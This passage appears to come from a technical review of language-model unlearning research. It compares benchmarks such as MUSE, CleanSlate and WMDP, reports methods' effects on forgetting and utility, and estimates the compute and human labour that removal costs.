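OBLIVIATE removed one fixed set of novels, so its results give little idea of how the damage changes with the amount of text removed. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount. It used one collection built from the Harry Potter books and another from BBC articles, and tested forget sets of up to 3.3 million tokens with the articles. TOFU has about 0.15 million tokens.

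### Teaching a model the news first

To know exactly what the model had learned, Lee and colleagues chose articles that the BBC published after the release of Llama 2 7B. They split the articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set that the model never saw. They fine-tuned the model on the forget and retain sets together for five passes, then tried to make it unlearn the forget set. The retrained model used for comparison is a fresh copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the retain set alone. A separate set of BBC articles served as coherence data.

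MUSE scores copying, knowledge and utility from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's words match the correct text. For copying, the model continues a removed article from its opening. For knowledge, it answers questions that GPT-4 wrote about the removed articles, such as "What position has Stuart McDonald MP been appointed to?" (the answer is the SNP's new treasurer). For utility, it answers similar questions about the retained articles, so this score measures recall of other news rather than general ability.

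Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Six come from using gradient ascent and NPO, the variant with a built-in brake, in three ways each: alone, with ordinary training on the coherence data, and with a KL penalty on that data. The other two start by overtraining a copy of the model on the forget set. Task Vector subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model, much as SKU does. Who's Harry Potter, in the form used here, leaves the original model's weights unchanged and, during generation, lowers the probability of tokens that overtraining made more likely.

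| Version | Copying removed articles | Knowledge of removed articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, ordinary training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
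| NPO, KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task Vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it never read, presumably because a sensible guess often shares words with the right answer. A good method should therefore bring the score close to 33, and a model that scores zero no longer gives sensible answers.

No method came close to the retrained model on both kinds of knowledge. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty lowered the model's knowledge score by 13.7 points on the removed articles, less than half of the 30.8 needed, and by 10.4 points on the retained ones. With ordinary training in place of the KL penalty, gradient ascent removed enough knowledge but also removed half of what the model should have kept. The 95% margins on these scores are about ±5 to 7 points, so the two methods with a KL penalty performed equally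 well, but both clearly fell short of the retrained model.

According to the paper's text, every method reduced utility by at least 24%, but its table shows a loss of only about 18% for NPO with the KL penalty. The table also shows no loss for Task Vector, because that method hardly changed the model's answers.

Plain gradient ascent may have scored zero partly because Lee and colleagues rarely checked the model. They measured utility after each pass through the forget set and stopped once it fell below the retrained model's. With full batches, a pass through 0.8 million tokens takes about 12 updates. On TOFU, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update and then collapsed, so a usable model may have existed before the first check here too.

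On the Harry Potter books, the methods with a KL penalty removed enough knowledge but did more damage. With the penalty, gradient ascent lowered knowledge of the books from 59.4 to 21.9, below the retrained model's 28.9, but it also lowered knowledge of a fan encyclopedia about the series from 66.9 to 37.2. Three of the paper's tables list the book corpus as 1.1 million tokens, and one lists it as 3.3 million. This doesn't affect the tests of scale, which used only news.

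A fourth measure concerns privacy. An attacker can try to work out whether a model was trained on a text from the probability the model assigns to it. After unlearning with a KL penalty, the removed articles were still almost as easy to detect as before. After ordinary training on coherence data, the model assigned the articles such low probabilities that they stood out. Detection matters to a person who wants their medical records removed, but much less to a developer removing insults.

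### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

To test scale, Lee and colleagues collected more BBC articles and ran gradient ascent and NPO, with and without coherence data, on forget sets of four sizes from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility fell as the forget set grew. Both methods had already reduced utility to zero without coherence data in the main experiment, so the useful evidence comes from the versions with it.

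Enlarging the forget set probably also changed the number of updates and the ratio of coherence data to forget data. A pass through 3.3 million tokens takes about 50 updates, compared with 12 for the smallest set, so a run with the same number of passes makes about four times as many updates. The paper lists 1.6 million tokens of coherence data, which is twice the size of the smallest forget set but half the size of the largest. A developer with more text to remove can hardly avoid the extra updates, but could easily collect more ordinary text.

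In practice, removal requests also arrive at different times. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks a company to delete her data, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. European law gives the company 30 days to act, so it can't wait to handle both requests together. To simulate successive requests, the researchers divided the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and unlearned them one after another, starting each time from the model left by the previous request. Utility tended to fall significantly as the requests accumulated.

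Both tests measured only utility, so they don't show whether the model forgot the larger sets as thoroughly as the small one, or whether the first batch of articles stayed forgotten after the fourth request.

### How far the results apply to bad answers

MUSE tests the removal of memorised articles, each of which has its own facts. Making a model forget who became the SNP's treasurer doesn't remove the name of a power station in another article, so the forget set has to contain everything the developer wants removed. Harmful answers have more in common with each other. Yao and colleagues' models stopped giving most of them on new prompts after training on at most 2,000 examples, and a developer with a hundred times as many might not need to use the rest. The fall in utility between 0.8 and 3.3 million tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much utility a model would lose when trained to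 stop harmful behaviour.

Arbitrary false answers, such as wrong birthdays, are more like the news articles, although a retrained model is the wrong standard for errors that were never in the training data. MUSE also scores "I don't know" the same as gibberish, because neither shares any words with the correct answer.

The damage to related knowledge is more likely to carry over. The removed and retained articles come from the same news service and share a style, just as a model's false answers resemble its true answers on the same subjects. Insults are easier to tell apart from ordinary text, so removing them may do less harm. The test with repeated requests is relevant to both false answers and insults, because users' complaints also arrive over time.

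### Using web pages as coherence data

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) uses coherence data from OpenWebText, a large public collection of web pages, instead of the BBC. Each update uses a fresh sample, so the model trains on far more varied text than the benchmark's own set provides. The same collection can be used for every request, so there is no need to find matching text each time.

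The mean teacher algorithm keeps two versions of the model. The working version is trained to unlearn the articles, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference version. After each update, the reference moves towards the working version, and with Klochkov's settings it moves by at most 0.5% of the distance between them. The working version can therefore move far from the original model, but only slowly.

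The forget loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, as in unlikelihood training. For a memorised token with p = 0.99, the gradient that lowers the token's score is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for gradient ascent, and it shrinks as the model forgets. In Klochkov's experiments, the mean teacher algorithm had trouble starting with gradient ascent or NPO, but not with this loss.

The table shows results on the news articles. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad exam that Klochkov added to the benchmark. The "modified penalty" replaces the KL divergence with an approximation based on squared differences.

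| Version | Copying removed articles | Knowledge of removed articles | Knowledge of retained articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 0.0 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 0.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| Mean teacher, KL penalty | 14.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
| Mean teacher, modified penalty | 8.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
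| Same, trained for longer | 8.5 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

With web pages as coherence data, the model kept a utility of 50.7 after gradient ascent with a KL penalty, compared with 44.8 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and forgot a similar amount. Klochkov attributes the improvement to the data, but the stopping rule may also have contributed. Klochkov stopped each run once the model copied no more than the retrained model did. Gradient ascent reached that point after three passes through the articles, whereas Lee and colleagues had used ten.

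The last row shows a weakness in the MUSE benchmark. The model's MMLU score fell to 19.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but its MUSE results were easily the best because it forgot the removed articles and remembered the others. A developer who tested only its knowledge of the retained articles would have missed the drop in MMLU.

Klochkov also repeated the test with four requests in sequence, using the mean teacher algorithm with the modified penalty and, for comparison, NPO with a KL penalty. Both preserved utility well. Since NPO did so without the mean teacher algorithm, the web pages are a more likely explanation than the algorithm, although Klochkov had to choose the number of updates per request because Lee and colleagues had not specified when to stop. The result is good evidence that the earlier decline was avoidable, but weaker evidence that the model stayed intact, because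 a single round with the modified penalty had already cut MMLU by nine points while utility barely changed.

### Blocking a topic without changing the weights

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) avoid cumulative damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject.

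The method selects the 20 strongest features among those that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For each prompt, it calculates the share of tokens that activate at least one of these features. If the share exceeds a threshold, the method sets the features to a large negative value while the model answers. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. For the news articles, Muhamed and colleagues chose a threshold that about 10% of the retained texts would exceed, triggering the intervention by mistake.

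They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, on the BBC articles. Their method then cut its knowledge score on the removed articles from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the retained ones fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. These scores stayed stable as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and over four successive removal requests. The fine-tuning methods they tested for comparison got substantially worse in both tests, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

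One reason for the stability is that a new request changes only the list of features. If the list grows, more harmless prompts will activate a feature on it, but Muhamed and colleagues can raise the threshold to compensate. The method may then miss more of the prompts it should block.

The test was also easier than the original one, because Gemma had memorised little of the articles to be removed. Before unlearning, it scored 29.5 on knowledge of these articles, lower than the 33.1 that the retrained Llama scored on articles it had never been trained on. A score of 0.4 is well below what sensible guesses would achieve, so the method probably disrupts the answers instead of making the model behave as if it had never been trained on the news.

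This kind of filter is not fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it. But the results suggest that a company that never releases its weights may not need to fine-tune the model again for every request.

### Newer results on the same tests

Later papers report better results at scale than the original paper did. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its fine-tuning method kept utility steady as the MUSE forget set grew and over successive requests, and outperformed the methods it was compared with. *FIT to Forget* (2026) is designed for a stream of requests. It filters out redundant data, chooses an unlearning algorithm for each request according to the data's importance, and changes only selected layers. On MUSE and TOFU, it balanced forgetting and utility better than two earlier methods for repeated requests.

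The most informative new comparison comes from Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, who reran both of MUSE's tests. Their own method trains two small models, one on the text to be removed and one on the text to be kept, and uses the difference between them to correct the large model's token scores:

new score = large model's score + α × (score from kept text − score from removed text)

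Suppose the small model trained on the removed articles gives "treasurer" a score of 6 and the other small model gives it 2. With α at 0.8, the large model's score for "treasurer" falls by 3.2, which makes the word about 25 times less likely relative to tokens whose scores don't change. The large model can either use the two small models each time it generates text or be fine-tuned on the forget set to imitate the corrected predictions.

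Both versions held up well on larger forget sets and repeated requests, as did every other method they tested except gradient ascent with ordinary training on coherence data. The differences among the methods that held up were within the margin of error. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they also checked whether the original forget set stayed forgotten.

The new results don't entirely contradict the old ones, because Merchant and Levy measured how far each method moved from its own starting performance. A method that loses a third of the model's utility on the first request and nothing afterwards looks perfectly stable on this measure. Their results are therefore evidence that further requests need not do much more damage, but they don't show how much damage the first request does.

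### Asking the same question many times

Most of these tests score only the model's most likely answer. But chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so asking again may produce a different answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) therefore generated many answers to each question and scored the most revealing one. If one answer in 50 reveals the information, the chance that at least one of 64 answers does so is 73%.

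Across TOFU, the MUSE news articles and WMDP, leaks rose sharply for almost every method as the number of answers increased. One question was about the new number of bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The most likely answers from three unlearned models were irrelevant or meaningless, but each model gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts.

The retrained model also produced 669 in its most revealing attempt, although it had never been trained on the article. A number close to 666 is a natural guess, so a correct answer among 64 attempts is weak evidence that a model retains anything from the article. Unlearning should instead be judged by how often the unlearned model leaks compared with a retrained one. Harmful answers are different, because dangerous instructions do the same harm whether the model retained them from training or inferred them. Reisizadeh and colleagues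 propose asking the model each question repeatedly during unlearning and adding the worst answers to the forget set. On TOFU, this reduced leaks almost to zero, even over 128 attempts.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested more directly whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the exact years of unrelated historical events, and divided them into five groups. They made a model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups contain no clues to the fifth, a correct answer must come from information still in the weights.

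They applied this test mainly to Llama 3 8B, using gradient ascent with coherence data, RMU and training on incorrect answers. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning did little damage to other abilities. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material, so the need to preserve utility wasn't what kept the methods from removing the facts.

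The outcome was different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger made up and taught to the model by fine-tuning. In the first version of this experiment, retraining recovered the birthdays too, but the dataset contained some names twice with different dates. After they corrected it, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on incorrect answers, though still high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there was little sign that the two successful methods had left the birthdays hidden in the model.

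Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, which teach a model new material and then remove it, may exaggerate how well unlearning works on older knowledge. The evidence comes from only one dataset, and its birthdays differ from the other facts in being invented as well as recently learned.

Material learned by fine-tuning can also survive unlearning. Klochkov took a model that had unlearned the BBC articles with the mean teacher algorithm and fine-tuned it on general instructions, which probably contained none of the same news. Its knowledge of the removed articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, most of the way back to the original 64.2, and its MMLU score recovered from 33.2% to 40.8%. The model had apparently lost some of its ability to answer questions, and when it regained that ability,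 it also regained its knowledge of the news. Copying hardly increased, from 12.3 to 14.3, so the articles' exact wording was much harder to restore than their facts.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that information is gone, because a different attack might still find it. To check that retraining can uncover hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays must still have been in the first half. Accuracy on the birthdays was 35% after unlearning, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

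The test works only for facts that are independent of one another. It could show whether a model still holds a set of dates, but not whether it has lost the ability to write insults. Retraining on some insults would teach the model to write others, so researchers could not tell whether it had kept the ability or relearned it.

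## Choosing the text to unlearn

The MUSE researchers knew exactly which articles their model had learned. A music publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a song can name the song, but someone still has to choose which passages to train against. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces the CleanSlate benchmark to test that choice.

CleanSlate covers 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from the free online library Project Gutenberg. It also has 12,088 questions about their contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, because a model that can no longer recite a book should still be able to discuss it.

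The lyrics of a well-known song appear in many places on the internet. In one collection of training text, at least 147 documents contain phrases from "Never Gonna Give You Up". Jha and colleagues also found its lyrics in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Some lyrics are older than their song. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so part of it was in the training text before the song came out.

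### Searching for a song

To measure recitation, Jha and colleagues cut each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters. They give the model the first 100 characters and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least one in a thousand. A typical request names 50 works, each with at least 5% of its passages extractable.

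Jha and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the forget set. Two use BM25, a word-matching score, to search different collections of training text. A third looks for the longest exact matches. The fourth takes every passage of the requested works that the test will use, which gives it an unfair advantage. They included it as a stress test, since no real developer would choose passages this way.

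The table gives averages for six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. All were trained with SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model's predictions.

| How the passages were chosen | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, original training text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
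| Word matching, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Exact matching | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| Test passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

Text matching suppressed the other works slightly more than the requested ones. Training on the test passages suppressed nearly everything, and the damage to other abilities varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 points on a set of reasoning problems, while OLMo 3 7B lost 0.1. Qwen3 8B's score on the questions about the works' contents fell 21.9 points, to about 13%.

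The test passages also made a larger forget set, and because every run made a single pass through its set, a larger set meant more updates. The largest model had 67,323 test passages, compared with at most 6,381 from text matching. But size can't explain the whole difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test set was only a third larger than the set from the larger word-matching search, yet suppression was 100% with the test set and 16.7% with the other.

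### The same passages with another method

According to the conference abstract of *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, text matching often leads to weak suppression, but the full results show that this depends heavily on the training method. Jha and colleagues also used the same forget sets with RMU and with UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself with a lowered score for the actual next token. Each table cell shows the fall in extractable passages for the requested works, then for the other works, averaged over three models.

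| How the passages were chosen | SimNPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, original training text | 10.5% / 18.7% | 32.8% / 35.5% | 98.2% / 83.5% |
| Word matching, later training text | 6.8% / 20.1% | 37.4% / 48.2% | 92.9% / 86.5% |
| Exact matching | 7.9% / 20.6% | 34.8% / 44.3% | 84.5% / 79.0% |
| Test passages | 100% / 84.9% | 67.5% / 66.1% | 100% / 84.1% |

With UNDIAL, ordinary text matching was nearly as effective as using the test passages. Part of the gap between methods may come from their settings. UNDIAL made two passes through the forget set, while SimNPO made only one and put a much smaller weight on its forget loss.

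No combination both suppressed the requested works strongly and spared the others. Jha and colleagues suspect this is because different works share phrases and sources. Another likely cause is that the coherence data in every run consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so the objective did not directly protect other lyrics. After SimNPO training on the test passages, which came almost entirely from songs, the other songs lost 99.5% of their extractable passages and the other books lost 66.9%. The models may have learned to stop reciting lyrics in general. Adding other songs' lyrics to the coherence data would test this, but Jha and colleagues did not try it.

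### A textbook written for unlearning

A request can also name a whole subject, such as biosecurity. Experts collected the forget sets for WMDP, the benchmark on biological and cyber attacks, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, say that such work may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their alternative needs only the subject's name:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists ten subfields.
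2. For each subfield it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800 in total.
3. It writes five short textbook chapters on each bullet point.

A program then splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

Zhu and colleagues score the result by taking the percentage fall in accuracy on the unwanted subject, subtracting the percentage fall on general tests, and halving the difference. In one run, Mistral 7B's accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative drop of 54.2%. Its general scores fell by 5.2%, so the run scored 24.5. If its biosecurity accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing with no loss on the general tests, it would have scored 31.5. The table averages the scores over two models and three unlearning methods. For Harry Potter, the comparison text is the novels themselves.

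| Subject | Expert-made set or novels | Textbook | Simple list of facts | Filtered web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 22.4 | 17.8 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 15.0 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 | not tested | not tested |

On biosecurity, the experts' set did better than the textbook in five of six comparisons, so Zhu and colleagues are generous in calling the textbooks comparable to expert-made data. The textbook's lead on cybersecurity comes from a single run in which the experts' set did very badly. On Harry Potter, the textbook did better in all six comparisons. That test is multiple-choice, and a textbook probably states the relevant facts more directly than a novel does. A textbook might work less well for stopping a model from reciting the novels, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

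Variety within the textbook seems to help. Without the bullet points, reading levels and subfields, the sentences became more alike and the Harry Potter score fell from 28.1 to 21.7. The cybersecurity score hardly changed.

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to the textbooks. It tested Llama 3 8B, which began with 71.1% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Training with OBLIVIATE lowered this to 32.1% on the experts' text, but only to 59.2% on the textbook. Accuracy fell to 24.4% with the paper's own approach, in which the target model writes the forget set so that the text matches what it knows. The experts' text remained better for cybersecurity, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that subject.

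### Thirty articles instead of 600

Other evidence suggests that a forget set for a broad subject can be very small. WMDP supplies about 25,000 articles, but the usual procedure trains on only the first 600 for each subject. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 10% or 5% of those 600. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU, a general exam.

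| Articles used | Biosecurity, RMU | MMLU, RMU | Biosecurity, NPO | MMLU, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 600 | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |
| 60 | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| 30 | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |

The results for cybersecurity were similar. Three methods that chose the articles more carefully were hardly better than picking them at random. With RMU, even six articles were enough after more than 70 passes through them.

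In these runs, training on 30 articles for 20 passes took as much computing as training on 600 articles for one pass. Using fewer articles would still save money for a developer who has to pay to collect or check each one.

Zhu and colleagues ran RMU for at most 100 steps of four examples each, so each run used no more than 400 of the 20,000 textbook sentences.

Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. They had a language model pick out the words about biology, chemistry and disease in the sampled articles, and training on those words alone produced most of the effect of training on the full articles. A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of all the keywords, since the same terms recur across articles. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) similarly found that hiding up to about 30% of the forget text barely changed the outcome.

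When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated mathematics problems, those that had unlearned from small samples regained their biosecurity knowledge faster in some cases. They resisted jailbreaks about as well as the other models.

### Why so little text can be enough

Pal and colleagues suspect that the examples in these forget sets are closely related, and that the effect would be much weaker if they were not. This is plausible for biosecurity, where a few dozen articles can cover much of the vocabulary.

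That explanation fits the BBC articles in MUSE poorly, because they report separate events. Pal and colleagues applied NPO to a random tenth of the articles to be removed, with half the usual number of passes. The score for copying the removed articles fell from 58.3 to 20.5, about the same as for a model that had never seen them. Knowledge of those articles fell from 62.9 to 42.3, although the training had left out nine tenths of them. Knowledge of the articles the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 54.3 to 38.5. The model had apparently become worse at answering questions about BBC news in general, and this largely explains why the small sample worked here.

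Training on a few articles can also make a model avoid a whole broad subject, including the harmless parts, but it does less damage outside that subject. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs with the cybersecurity textbook, Mistral's score on MMLU's ordinary computer-security questions fell from 66.0% to 33.7%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 57.4%.

Easy tests overstate how well this works. A model that scores 25% on the WMDP questions may have lost the knowledge, or it may produce nonsense whenever a biological term appears. Pal and colleagues' models continued passages about bacteria and vaccines with strings of symbols and disconnected words, whether the models were trained on the full set or on 5% of it. But easy tests can't fully explain the good results, because a model that produced nonsense on everything would also have failed MMLU.

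### A long list of separate false facts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 false statements about different people and places, and trains the model to unlearn 500 of them. If small samples work only because the examples share a subject, the model should still produce the other 9,500. If they work because the training is imprecise, the other false statements should become less likely, but so should true statements about similar people and places. The developer might not notice either failure if the tests are too easy, for example if they count blank answers as successes and include no questions about true facts.

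*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment close to this case. The researchers taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, then used gradient ascent on five of the ten. The facts were not false, but gradient ascent treats true and false answers alike.

| Answers | Probability before | Probability after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The five facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 |
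| The other five facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts became only slightly less likely than the facts the model was supposed to keep. Apart from the general damage, forgetting did not spread even to other facts about the same person. The developer would therefore have to include all 10,000 statements in the text to unlearn.

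Each statement may also need several wordings. Peleg and colleagues point out that forgetting must cover every way of asking about a fact, including indirect questions. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that existing methods generalise poorly to reworded questions and to questions that require one step of reasoning. When Xu and colleagues added rewordings to TOFU's smallest forget set, the forgetting score rose with all five methods they tried, from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE but only from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO.

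If a model can work out a fact from other facts, the forget set may need to include those too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples each, one of which included such supporting facts. With NPO and coherence data, including them raised the unlearning score from 0.716 to 0.883 but lowered the score for nearby knowledge from 0.924 to 0.891.

Including statements that the model never learned in the forget set can damage its other knowledge. When Kim and colleagues added five such facts per author, the probability of the answers about other authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 without the added facts, with almost no gain in forgetting. The false answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval may cause the same problem when a developer uses them on a different model.

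Kim and colleagues therefore build the forget set by prompting the target model for information about a person. They turn its claims into questions, ask each one several times, and discard the claims that the model does not repeat consistently. This would remove most random guesses but keep false claims that the model repeats consistently, which unlearning is better at weakening than it is at preventing guesses.

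*GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10 or 20 examples of the unwanted content. It averages their gradients, then searches the training data for a small set of texts whose combined gradients point in nearly the same direction. One test was to find 100 Harry Potter passages among about 15,000 general instructions. The method suits content with a common theme, and the paper suggests splitting a mixed set into several requests. For 10,000 unrelated false statements, that could mean thousands of separate searches, and a statement the model made up may have no source in the training data.

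## How the costs grow with the number of tokens

Finding the text to remove is only one of the costs. The table compares eight of the cases, but its last column can't be used to rank them because each project measured a different kind of loss.

| Source | Unwanted output | Labels | Coherence data | Weights | What the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Answers to harmful requests | 100 to 2,000 written refusals | 20,000 general instructions | 7 and 13 billion | Almost nothing on benchmarks, but more needless refusals |
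| Gekhman and colleagues | Guesses at unknown facts | "I don't know" for about 3,000 questions | About 3,000 questions with known answers | Not published | About a sixth of its correct answers |
| Yao and colleagues | Harmful answers | At most 2,000 answers marked unsafe | Normal questions and answers | 1.3 to 7 billion | Sensible answers to some reasonable questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Invented names and insults | Single words | Harmless words in the same outputs | 0.2 and 1 billion | The original wording of about 60% of replies to comments |
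| Gu, Zhang and colleagues | False sentences | Sentence labels from a model | Better answers to the same questions | 8 billion | About a quarter of the correct facts in biographies |
| OBLIVIATE | The Harry Potter books | A word list by GPT-4o | Three documents for each one removed | 7 billion | Less than a point on MMLU |
| Lee and colleagues | News articles | Only the choice of articles | 1.6 million tokens of other articles | 7 billion | 18% to 100% of its knowledge of other articles, except with one method that barely forgot |
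| Jha and colleagues | Recited songs and books | Titles, then a text search | 1,646 Wikipedia passages | 7 to 32 billion | 0.4 to 5.5 points on general tests with SimNPO |

Researchers needed at most about 2,000 labelled examples to change how a model responds to harmful requests. They trained on seven novels or 0.8 million tokens of news to remove particular content. No published model size in the table exceeds 32 billion weights, so any figure for a much larger model is an extrapolation.

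### Computing

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight to read or generate a token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the program also has to work out how to change each weight. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use these standard estimates. For unlearning with a KL penalty, the same estimates imply:

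operations = N × E × (6 × (F + R) + 2 × R)

N is the number of weights, E is the number of passes, and F and R are the numbers of forget and coherence tokens in each pass. The last term covers computing the original model's predictions on the coherence data.

These figures are illustrative calculations, not published measurements. Suppose a developer removes 3.3 million tokens, as in the largest MUSE test, from a model with 7 billion weights, using an equal number of coherence tokens and 10 passes. This would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At an assumed sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one processor would finish in about 2.2 hours.

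Measured times are similar to calculated ones. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) timed several methods on an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. NPO with a KL penalty took 68 minutes to unlearn 0.8 million tokens of news. The same kind of calculation gives 33 minutes for ten passes with an equal amount of coherence data, so the calculated times may be too low by a factor of about two.

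The computation required grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the number of passes and the size of the model. With equal amounts of forget and coherence data, each forget token takes 14 operations per weight in each pass. With three coherence tokens for each forget token, as in OBLIVIATE, the figure would be 30.

Lee and colleagues describe the cost of these methods as generally negligible compared with retraining. By the same estimate, the original training of Llama 2 7B on about two trillion tokens took about 26,000 times as many operations as the example above.

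Keeping the original model in memory also takes about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each, however much text the developer removes. Saving its predictions in advance would avoid running it again on every pass, but storing a probability for each of Llama 2's 32,000 vocabulary items at each of 3.3 million positions would take about 211 gigabytes.

### How much ordinary text is enough

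The formula does not determine how large R has to be. Coherence data protects what the model should keep, which does not grow when there is more to remove. A developer can therefore reuse one large collection, although training still has to process some of it at every step.

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of coherence data, which consisted of Wikipedia passages. Their method, UUE, inserts an extra matrix after several of the model's middle layers. It uses the coherence data to find directions in the model's internal activity that ordinary text hardly uses, then changes the model only along those directions. Utility held up when they moderately reduced the number of passages, but fell when they used far fewer. The forget set had only 40 questions, so the test does not show whether a larger one would need more coherence data.

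UUE condenses the coherence data into a table whose size does not depend on the amount of text. For a model like Llama 2 7B, the table has about 17 million numbers per edited layer. A formula then gives the final change to the model in one step, without gradual training.

That step took only 5.5% of the running time. Most of the rest went into analysing the coherence data and working out how to change the model's response to each forget token, and this work does grow with the length of the text. When Wang and colleagues used UUE to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score also fell from 60.8% to 48.7%.

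### Reading and checking

Reading takes much longer than computing. If a token averages three quarters of a word, 3.3 million tokens are about 2.5 million words, which take 165 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checking facts takes even longer. The ANAH annotators typically spent 20 minutes on an answer of fewer than three sentences. Assuming 60 words per answer, checking the same text would take about 14,000 hours.

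| Text to remove | Processor time | Reading | Checking facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million tokens | 2.2 hours | 165 hours | 14,000 hours |
| 3.3 billion tokens | 2,250 hours | 165,000 hours | 14 million hours |

A hundred processors could do the larger training job in about a day. Reading the text would take about 80 people a year.

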